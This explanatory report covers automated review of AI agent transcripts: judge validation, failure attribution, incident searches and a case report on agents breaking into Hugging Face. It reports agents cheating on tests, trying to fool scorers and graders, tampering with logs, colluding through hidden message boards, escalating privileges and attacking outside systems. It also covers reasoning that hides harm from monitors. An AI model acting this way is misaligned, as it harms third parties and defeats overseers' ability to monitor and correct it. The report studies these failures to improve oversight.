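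In Scout, a validation set is a file that pairs each transcript with the expected answer. Researchers can add labels while reading transcripts or scan results, and can set some cases aside for a final test. As Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains, Scout's summary shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of negative cases that the scanner correctly leaves unflagged. Balanced accuracy is better than plain accuracy when the behaviour is rare. If 5% of runs contain the behaviour, a scanner that flags nothing has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

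Balanced accuracy can still mislead someone planning a large scan. Suppose a scanner flags 95% of the runs that contain a behaviour and correctly clears 95% of the rest. If one run in a hundred contains the behaviour, scanning 10,000 transcripts will produce 95 correct flags and 495 false ones. A validation set with equal numbers of runs with and without the behaviour would not reveal this problem, because 95% of the flags would be correct.

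The Cybench researchers sorted runs into four categories:

- *No refusal*: the agent makes an earnest attempt.
- *Partial refusal*: the agent objects at some point but makes real progress.
- *Indirect refusal*: the agent avoids the task without openly refusing.
- *Critical refusal*: the agent keeps refusing and never tries.

To save money, the researchers considered having the judge stop reading at the first refusal. They decided to have it read whole transcripts because some models refuse at first and then do the work. One researcher labelled 400 samples to check the scanner, which chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and has a maximum of 1.

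That score is nearly perfect, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the paper reports that judges do better with explicit signs than with subtle ones. The score also measures agreement with one person's labels. The write-up names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives the score for Sonnet 4, and it describes the validation set as 25% of the data, although 400 is 32% of 1,247.

The researchers revised the definition even after the scanner had scored well. While reviewing the validation results, they noticed that some models gave up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or the environment was faulty. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again, and they report that it then separated the kinds of non-compliance better. The change also widened what "refusal" means. An agent that sincerely but wrongly concludes that a task is impossible is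 making a mistake rather than refusing, and readers may not realise that the final count includes such cases.

### Finding behaviour that nobody has defined

Researchers also need tools for finding behaviour they have not thought of. One common method is embedding search. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The program does the same to the search query and returns the passages with the closest lists. It usually measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors:

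similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Clustering programs can use the same embeddings to sort passages into groups. Embeddings take little computation, because the program calculates each one once and can reuse it for every search. But passages on the same subject may have similar embeddings even when they describe opposite behaviour, such as "I will edit the tests" and "I will not edit the tests".

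Docent uses language models to read transcripts. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes four functions. Docent summarises the main steps of each run and links to where each one occurs. It searches every transcript for a behaviour the user describes in plain words. It also groups the search results, starting with a short description of how each transcript matches the search. A large model then proposes groups, a smaller one assigns each description to a group, and Docent adjusts the groups so that they overlap little and cover all the results. Finally, Docent can restart an agent from an earlier step after the user has changed something.

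Broad searches can reveal unexpected behavior. When Transluce asked whether GPT-4o had done anything irrelevant to its task, Docent found ten cases in which the model got stuck and began writing gibberish, including a passage about "chestnut facts". On τ-Bench Airline, a search found two runs in which Claude gave a customer a $100 voucher against the airline's policy, once out of sympathy for a passenger whose wife had died.

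### What Docent found in InterCode

Transluce's most useful demonstration was on InterCode, a set of school-level hacking exercises. GPT-4o had attempted each of 79 tasks five times and succeeded in 68.6% of the runs. Meng and colleagues asked Docent to group the reasons why the agent got stuck. Many of the groups involved missing software, so they then asked Docent to group the tools the agent had tried to use but could not find. After they installed 14 packages and turned on network access, GPT-4o's score rose to 78%, equivalent to about 37 more successes in 395 runs.

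Transluce's summary attributes the improvement to the packages. But network access was added at the same time, and at least one task needed it, so the two scores show that the computer's setup lowered the original score, but not how much each change contributed.

The agent still failed all five attempts at 11 tasks. Meng and colleagues examined these by hand and found that four were broken. One was to identify the owner of an internet address, but the owner had changed since the task was written. Two required viewing an image, which the scaffold did not allow.

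For the other seven tasks, the researchers used Docent's restart function. Docent saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine during a run, so a user can edit a message, a command or a tool's output and continue from that point. With this kind of help, GPT-4o solved five of the seven. In one case, pointing out a file named "hidden" was enough. In another, the researchers had to rewrite the agent's code three times to show it that variables did not carry over between commands. A success after a hint shows which step was missing, but it isn't evidence that the agent could have solved the task alone.

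Restarting can also test whether a success was genuine. In a search for shortcuts on Cybench, Docent found a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the secret flag in a configuration file that the test's builders had accidentally exposed. When Transluce removed the flag from the tool's output, Claude failed all ten further attempts.

Another restart involved AgentHarm, a test of whether agents help with harmful requests. Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message showed a file path containing the words "benchmark" and "harmful_tools". When those words were removed from the path, it complied. The file path may therefore have caused the refusal, but confirming this would take repeated runs.

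Meng and colleagues say that Docent's summaries often contained false positives and that they had not yet measured its precision or recall. The InterCode findings do not depend on either measure, because the researchers repaired the environment, reran the agent and checked the broken tasks themselves.

### Letting an agent do the analysis

Docent users now ask a coding agent, such as Claude Code, to investigate a collection of transcripts. Transluce no longer recommends Docent's original search, clustering and rubric refinement as the main way to use the tool. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that a coding agent may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples to fit its conclusions, and that none of this is visible in the finished report. Docent therefore has the agent write its method as a short program, called an analysis plan, which the user can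 review before paying for the model calls.

A plan has two main kinds of step. A query step selects data by exact rules, as in a database. A reading step sends the selected data to a model, with one call for each row of the query's results. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query picks 100 transcripts, and a reading step makes 100 calls to summarise the mistakes in each. Another query gathers the summaries into a single row, so the last reading step makes one call to sort them into five to ten categories. Docent keeps the results of steps that haven't changed, so they don't have to run again when someone adds a step and reruns the plan.

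In Transluce's demonstration, the agent selected 200 passing runs from SWE-rebench, a software repair test, and had a judge score each for signs of cheating. Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. The agent's plan shows which runs it selected and exactly what it asked about them, but a person still has to read the transcripts to know whether the judge was right.

Transluce's documentation also warns against leading questions. A model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference whether or not one exists. Transluce advises asking about each transcript separately, for example how long the agent explored the files, and then comparing the totals.

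Some differences can be found without a judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Transluce's analysis, which appears on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, traced the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Transluce concluded that the newer model was not less capable, although speed is arguably part of performance on a timed test.

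### Running and reporting a full scan

Before scanning a whole collection, Meridian Labs suggests trying ten transcripts, then 20, and reading the results each time. Scout stores earlier answers, so the user pays only for the new transcripts in the second trial. For large scans, most of the big model providers charge about half price if the user can wait, usually an hour but sometimes a day. If several scanners read the same transcript, Scout can order their requests so that Anthropic's models reuse the stored text. *Running Scout Scans* describes how METR runs scanners for reward hacking, sandbagging and broken environments this way, on the same system as its tests.

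Scans of this size usually include some errors. Scout records each failed transcript and continues, and the user can retry the failures or mark the scan complete without them. Leaving out the failed transcripts could bias the result if, for example, the judge refused to read the most dangerous ones.

A scan turns the transcripts into a table with one row for each result. Researchers can use the table to decide what to repair or which runs to repeat, or analyse it statistically. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends comparing each rate with a baseline and confirming it with a second kind of evidence. For instance, if a scanner flags runs where agents seem to struggle, those runs should also contain more errors or take longer. Quoted examples can illustrate a finding, but the evidence for it should come from the whole set of transcripts.

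Repeating the scan requires the judge's model, its full instructions, the rule for merging segments and the validation results. A new model needs a new validation, even with the same instructions, because it may interpret them differently. Little research exists on how large that validation should be. The paper also lists as open questions how much judges' accuracy falls on longer transcripts and how much their answers change when the same scan runs twice. It describes much of its advice as based on informal experiments.

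## How much automated review misses

Model judges recognise refusals well but are much worse at finding where a long run went wrong. AI companies have begun to search millions of old transcripts for serious incidents, and in these searches one missed incident can matter more than thousands of correct labels.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In failure attribution, a model reads the transcript of a failed run and identifies the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made this a standard test. Human annotators labelled the agent and step for each of its 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Some of the runs are short and computer-generated, while the others, called hand-crafted, are longer and more complicated. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original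 accuracy at identifying the step as 25.5% on the generated runs and 8.8% on the hand-crafted ones.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find every error in an agent's transcript and put each into one of more than 20 categories, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading a tool's output. The dataset has 148 transcripts of agents doing web research or repairing software, in which four annotators found 841 errors. The strictest score, joint accuracy, requires both the right location and the right category. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research transcripts and 5% on the software transcripts.

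Those scores understate how well the model located errors. Gemini located 55% of the errors in the research runs and lost most of its marks for assigning the wrong categories. It located only 24% in the software runs, whose transcripts averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Three of the eight models could not process these transcripts at all. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) notes that they also contain more tool calls per task. Nearly all the models scored zero on one category of error, in which the agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. A reader can notice these errors only by remembering the earlier text too.

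Newer models do somewhat better. In *ReCast* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read the Who&When runs one step at a time and identified the right step in about 32% of the generated runs and 19% of the hand-crafted ones. Larger models aren't reliably better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on the generated runs than one a third of its size, and commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller ones on the hand-crafted runs.

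A search procedure helps more. *FALAT* (2026) identifies which earlier decisions, messages and tool outputs each step depended on, and follows those links back from the failure. It reached 46.0% on the generated runs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first filters out irrelevant parts of the record, and reports 50.0% for identifying the step and 72.3% for identifying the agent.

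Most of these runs are short by current standards. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. The tasks include software repair, travel planning and web browsing, and the failures arose naturally. The goal is to identify the earliest decisive error that was never repaired, and half of these errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run.

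Five existing methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, identified the right step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs but only 3% to 13% of the LongRCA runs. FALAT did worst on LongRCA, at 2.8%. The two collections differ in their tasks and their definitions of a step, so the greater length of the LongRCA runs may not explain the whole drop.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, RCTA, summarises the run in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, and then retrieves the original text of those steps. It also retrieves the instructions one agent gave another, so the model can judge whether they already contained the error. The table compares RCTA with a single prompt containing the whole log. LongRCA-Mini is a fixed sample of 200 runs.

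| Test | Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, generated | FALAT, best configuration | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | FALAT, best configuration | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| LongRCA, all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single prompt | 26.2% | 7.6% |
| LongRCA, all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA-Mini | GPT-5.6 Sol, single prompt | 53.0% | 17.0% |
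| LongRCA-Mini | GPT-5.6 Sol, RCTA | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| LongRCA-Mini | Kimi K3, RCTA | 61.5% | 31.5% |

Even the best of these combinations named the wrong step in more than two thirds of the long runs.

### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

Part of the gap exists because a run has fewer agents than steps. In a run with four agents and 150 steps, a random guess would be right 25% of the time for the agent and less than 1% of the time for the step. Some agents also cause more failures than others, which makes the agent easier to guess. On LongRCA, always naming the role most often at fault in each source of runs would be right 40.3% of the time, and RCTA's 51.1% is only 10.8 points higher.

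A model can also identify the agent at fault from the consequences of its mistake, since the same agent may repeat the error or build on it for many steps. To identify the step at fault, the model has to find where the error first entered, and rule out earlier errors that were later fixed and later steps that only passed the error on. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another follows it exactly, LongRCA's rules place the error at the instruction.

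In one LongRCA travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered the whole two-night stay. Later agents checked the budget several times and corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities total, but none of them questioned the hotel price. The label marks step 73, where the misreading began. The hotel the team chose first appears at step 74, in the same output. A model that answered "74" would have scored zero despite understanding the failure.

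Allowing an error of up to five steps raises RCTA's score from 24.1% to 37.4% on LongRCA, and *FALAT* reports a rise from 29.1% to 53.4% on the hand-crafted runs. An answer that close is often good enough for debugging an agent, but more than 60% of RCTA's answers on LongRCA were further off or invalid.

Long runs seem to make the first error particularly hard to find. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at judging individual steps was 4 to 13 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs than overall, while their accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower.

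### Whether the labels are right

People disagree about the decisive step too. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the benchmark excludes 60 of 1,200 runs, some because they remained ambiguous.

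By a rough estimate, a model scoring 30% is still far behind a person. If the experts had always sided with one of the two annotators, the average annotator would have matched the final label about 70% of the time (40.3% plus half of the remaining 59.7%).

Agreement can be much higher on other material. *AgentRx* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 for its 170 hand-labelled failures.

Even settled labels of where a run went wrong can be doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a full rereading of 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 37 of the 88, the fault entered before the step originally labeled decisive, so a model that traced the failure further back than the annotators did would be marked down. The same study found that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A later reader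 of these transcripts therefore often has the evidence needed to catch the mistake.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes the premise that each failure has one decisive step, arguing that several causes may be defensible. *Who&When Pro* (2026) works around this problem by creating the error deliberately. It replays the opening of a successful run exactly and then injects a failure, which gives 12,326 failed runs with a known origin. But these runs average only 7.5 steps, and an injected error may be easier or harder to notice than one an agent makes on its own.

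Naagarajan and Streif show that labels can also make a method look more accurate than it is. In their collection of failures from τ-bench, a customer-service test, a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. In most of these failures the agent gave up and handed the customer to a person, and the label marks that point by convention. When they replayed the runs to look for an action that had made success impossible, they found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, the last-step rule did about as well as chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule, and several published systems still beat it clearly.

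### Telling whether anything went wrong

Attribution benchmarks tell the model that the run failed, but someone searching old transcripts has to find that out first.

Naagarajan and Streif asked the open model Mistral-24B whether each τ-bench run had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. They also ranked the runs by the probability behind each verdict and measured the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen success. The judge scored 0.433, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.5 expected by chance. Success on τ-bench depends on the final state of the airline's or shop's database, and a conversation can read the same whether or not the agent made the right change.

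Mistral-24B is far from the strongest judge available, and it was tested with only one prompt. But Naagarajan and Streif also cite a study by Advani that tried five judges with five prompting strategies on a newer version of the benchmark, and none scored above 0.65. Naagarajan and Streif reached 0.787 by measuring how far the agent's internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) differed from those in successful runs. On failures with no tool error, the score dropped to 0.624. They advise using such a detector to decide which runs people should read first.

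An agent's stated reasoning can also mislead a judge. In one of the incidents described below, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, while writing in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic later tested its after-the-fact transcript monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 with a second filter behind it, on this run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when the transcript included the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results.

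Removing the reasoning would be a bad general rule. In another incident, Anthropic found that the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the agent had not noticed the harm and written about it. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning, and reading the transcripts where the answers differ, would catch both cases but require two monitor runs per transcript.

### Searching old runs for incidents

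In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. An AI agent reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and Anthropic reported them on 30 July.

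The collection was missing a set of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They scanned these runs and found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

The judge was never given those transcripts, so a more accurate judge would not have helped. The usual check, rereading a random sample of what the scanner had cleared, would also have missed them because the sample would have come from the same 141,000. The staff found the gap because they had to list the runs again for a different purpose. Routinely comparing the number of transcripts scanned with an independent count of runs, such as from billing records or the job scheduler's log, could provide the same check.

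Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments and logs of sub-agents. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

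The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic had already found some. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an earlier scan of recent internal tests. No agent had broken out of Anthropic's own sandboxes (the closed environments that contain agents), but some had exploited faults in how staff set up the sandboxes. None of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox.

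Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but small check. If a scan catches a share r of all incidents, it catches four out of four with probability r⁴, which is at least 5% whenever r is at least about 47%. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, the result would be compatible with a scan that misses half of them. They were not a random sample, because the scan's designers already knew what these incidents looked like.

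AISI's search was much smaller. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a review of all 122 runs of that test that combined automated scanning with expert reading. The review found 19 actions beyond the test's limits, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

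The 122 runs were few enough for experts to check the scanner's work, so this count is probably more reliable than the result of any of the larger searches. The search still depended on a network alert to show there was something to look for. AISI has since begun auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### OpenAI's search for trends

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and test runs to see how the behaviour had developed. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which OpenAI admits is hard to distinguish from legitimate resourcefulness.

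In one training run, agents also probed and exploited their surroundings more and more often. One agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no setting for it. It found that its browser had root privileges (full control of the machine), gave itself the same privileges, and altered the running program. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over the same kind of training, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, became much more common.

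A scanner that misses many cases can still measure trends like these more accurately than totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true rate of probing rises from 1% to 3% of runs and a scanner catches half the cases. The measured rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is too low but still correctly shows a tripling. The trend is accurate only if the scanner catches the same share of cases throughout training. If agents describe their plans more openly as training goes on, the measured rate will rise even when nothing else has changed, and if they become less open, the scanner may miss a real rise. Checking a sample by hand from early, middle and late training would show whether the share caught had changed.

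OpenAI says it improved its recall for this behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". Many of the relevant runs existed before the incident, but OpenAI's researchers did not know what to search for. Reviewers may therefore need to repeat earlier searches that found nothing whenever someone discovers a new kind of misconduct.

OpenAI also found agents trying to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders. It reports that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the tool-call record changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is encouraging, but searching those logs would be a poor way to find a successful attempt.

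### False alarms

In a search of this size, even an accurate judge raises a great many false alarms. Anthropic's first scan passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude. Suppose that Claude wrongly reported a serious incident in 1% of the harmless ones, which would be a good result for most judges. The calculation is

9,200,000 × 0.01 = 92,000 false alarms.

At five minutes each (also an assumption), checking them would take a person about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. If there were ten real incidents among them, about one alarm in 9,200 would be genuine. To cut false alarms to 92, the judge could wrongly flag only one harmless transcript in 100,000.

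A company can reduce false alarms by adding rounds of review or raising the alarm threshold, but either can also discard real cases. For example, if a second judge clears 99% of the false alarms, 920 remain, and it might also wrongly clear 10% of the real incidents. If both judges are built on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, so the second may remove fewer false alarms than its standalone accuracy suggests. METR's analysis agents made errors even on the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face case.

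People who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic had this problem with its training environments, where automated monitors flagged possible faults and staff decided how to respond. By spring 2026, the flags were arriving faster than staff could handle them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

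### Missed cases

Suppose that, to look for missed cases, reviewers read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the first scan did not flag, and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts contained an incident, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that the sample leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

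So the reviewers could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain an incident. Anthropic had about 472 million unflagged transcripts, so a 1% limit would still allow up to about 4.7 million transcripts with incidents.

The calculation shows only that a sample of 300 is too small to reveal much about events this rare. Nobody thinks that Anthropic overlooked millions of break-ins. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of n transcripts puts the upper limit on the incident rate at about 3/n. To show that fewer than 100 incidents remained among 472 million transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 14 million and find every one of them clean.

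| Clean transcripts read | Upper limit on the share with an incident | Upper limit among 472 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 4.7 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 470,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 4,700 |
| 14 million | 0.00002% | 100 |

These limits also assume that the reviewers recognise an incident when they read one.

A more efficient method is to test the scanner on cases where the answer is known. Researchers could take transcripts of real or staged incidents, change the names and details, and mix them into the collection. If the scan found all 300 planted cases, its recall for cases of that kind would be at least 99% with 95% confidence. Three hundred transcripts would be enough for this strong claim because the test measures the share of incidents that the scan catches, rather than the share of ordinary transcripts that contain one. The planted cases would have to be varied, however,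 since 300 copies of the PyPI attack would show only that the scan can find that attack.

Reviewers can also focus their samples on transcripts where missed incidents are likely. Anthropic's first scan looked for public addresses, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in the folder names of an internal server. A filter for public addresses might miss a run in which an agent did only that. Reading a few thousand unflagged hacking tests would probably reveal more of these gaps than reading the same number of transcripts drawn from all 472 million.

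### What "we found no others" can mean

A search finds an incident only if the collection includes the transcript, the first filter selects it, the judge recognises the incident, and the people who check the alarms accept it as real. If each stage keeps a hypothetical 90% of the real incidents that reach it, the whole search finds 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and misses a third of incidents even though each stage performs well.

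A search like that is still worth running. Suppose someone thought before the search that there was a 50% chance that one more incident existed. If the search had a 66% chance of finding such an incident but found nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 26%. If the search had a 95% chance of finding it, the chance falls to about 5%. A company that says it found no other incidents should therefore also publish the recall of its search and how it established that the collection was complete.

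How much a review misses also depends on the kind of incident. An agent that attacks an outside company leaves traces on that company's systems, and the victim may find them first. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into four days before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents. But an agent that cheats on a test or looks through files it should have left alone may leave no trace outside its own transcript. Anthropic's search is therefore fairly good evidence that those 481 million transcripts don't contain many more attacks like the four it knew about, but much weaker evidence about misconduct that leaves no outside traces. It also can't rule out an attack in a run whose transcript was missing from the collection, as the fourth incident's transcript was at first.

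## Case report: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face had to work out how more than a thousand agents had carried it out together, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had searched their old transcripts to find out whether anything had gone wrong. There are three main accounts of the break-in. Hugging Face wrote one from logs the attackers had left behind, OpenAI wrote another from its own systems and transcripts, and outside investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote a third from the agents' transcripts and messages.

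### What happened

On 7 July OpenAI resumed testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task the agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a flag. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all installed software from the same package server. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used that server to leave a request for help. Other agents found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR estimates that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files.

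The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that scorer.

Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets, first to read files and then to run commands on its servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that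 OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Early on 12 July the agents reached private databases and code. Around 01:30 UTC a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

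### Six days on site

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. On 29 July, the three investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they reported gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

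| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | Little with confidence; the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The kinds of message, approximate times, how agents reasoned about ethics |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote and read the messages, how the large joint projects developed, that some tool results were false |

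OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the flaws the agents exploited. This search could find the agents that broke in, but it could miss agents that gave orders, built tools or did work that later turned out to matter. For the third visit, OpenAI instead took every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

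The message board was a separate source. OpenAI's copy had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with a prefix the agents used for messages. More than a million of those were file fragments, because agents had to cut files into pieces to post them. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. They and an OpenAI researcher also looked into the other 18.8 million entries, which did not seem to be deliberate communication.

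### Tracing messages to their writers

The investigators couldn't tell from the transcripts alone how many were missing. But the message board was a separate record of the agents' activity, so the investigators could pick messages at random and check whether they had the transcript of the agent that wrote each one.

They first tried this on the second visit. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the writers of six. A sample of 15 is too small for either count to be precise, and three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, kept roughly 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the first dataset contained roughly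 30% of the relevant activity, which meant the investigators had lacked the transcripts of most of the agents that carried out the attack.

On the third visit, they drew a new sample of 100 messages. An analysis agent found the exact tool call behind 93 of them and attributed six more to a particular agent without finding the action itself. METR concludes that the agents in its final dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. It estimates that the transcripts contain a smaller share of board activity, a bit over 90%, because many of them have gaps or end too early.

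These estimates are plausible but slightly stronger than a sample of 100 can support. The true share of messages that can be attributed could be as low as 95%, given 99 in the sample, and the share with exact matches could be as low as about 87%, given 93. However, a second method gave a similar answer. The investigators used the timing of container resets to estimate that the resets had erased 3% to 4% of what these agents did after they found the board.

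The sample also gives more weight to agents that posted often. An agent that read the board, acted on what it learned and posted only once would rarely appear in it, and leaving that agent out would hardly change the result. The sample also doesn't cover messages that agents left elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package server. METR found this consistent with what it saw but did not investigate it carefully. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

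### Working out the times

The board's entries had timestamps, but the investigators had to estimate the times of actions in the transcripts by interpolating between clock readings. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at message 100 and 14:30 at message 160. Message 120 is a third of the way between them, so the method puts it at 14:10. The method assumes every message takes equally long. If one command between messages 100 and 120 had run for 25 of the 30 minutes, the true time would be about 14:27.

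To test the method, the investigators hid known clock readings one at a time and estimated them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes. This test overrepresents stretches with many clock readings. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. Ten of these had clock readings, which were right to within seconds, and the other ten had interpolated times, which were right to within a few minutes. Near the start or end of a transcript, an estimate could be hours out.

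The estimated times are good enough for most of the story. The rush to join the attack on 11 July lasted for hours, so errors of a few minutes don't change the account of it. But the estimates are often too imprecise to show which of two agents did something first. One classifier result put an act of record tampering before the message board existed, and METR thinks the order, the time or the label must be wrong. The published accounts also disagree on when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. METR puts it at around 16:00 UTC, while an agent's reasoning quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives 17:24:54, without a time zone. The two accounts may be describing different agents.

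### Twelve sweeps

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A transcript of three million tokens contains roughly 2.25 million words, which would take a person 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take nearly a hundred years of full-time work.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do nearly all of the reading. They ran twelve classifier sweeps over the full collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents despite a downside. In each sweep, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked further into some of the transcripts and wrote a report. The investigators used about $400,000 of model time, or around $300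 per transcript. OpenAI provided it free and raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The results are not equally reliable. One sweep, for agents that had considered warning a human about what was happening, returned ten cases. METR accepts between three and six of them, and none of those agents gave a warning. Ten cases are few enough to check one by one, but the figure of 700 attackers also comes from a sweep, and nobody could check 700 transcripts of this length in the time available.

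The sweep for communication outside the main board also missed a method that agents used, which turned up in a different sweep about deleted messages. The investigators had little time to read their analysis agents' final reports on three other subjects (joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks).

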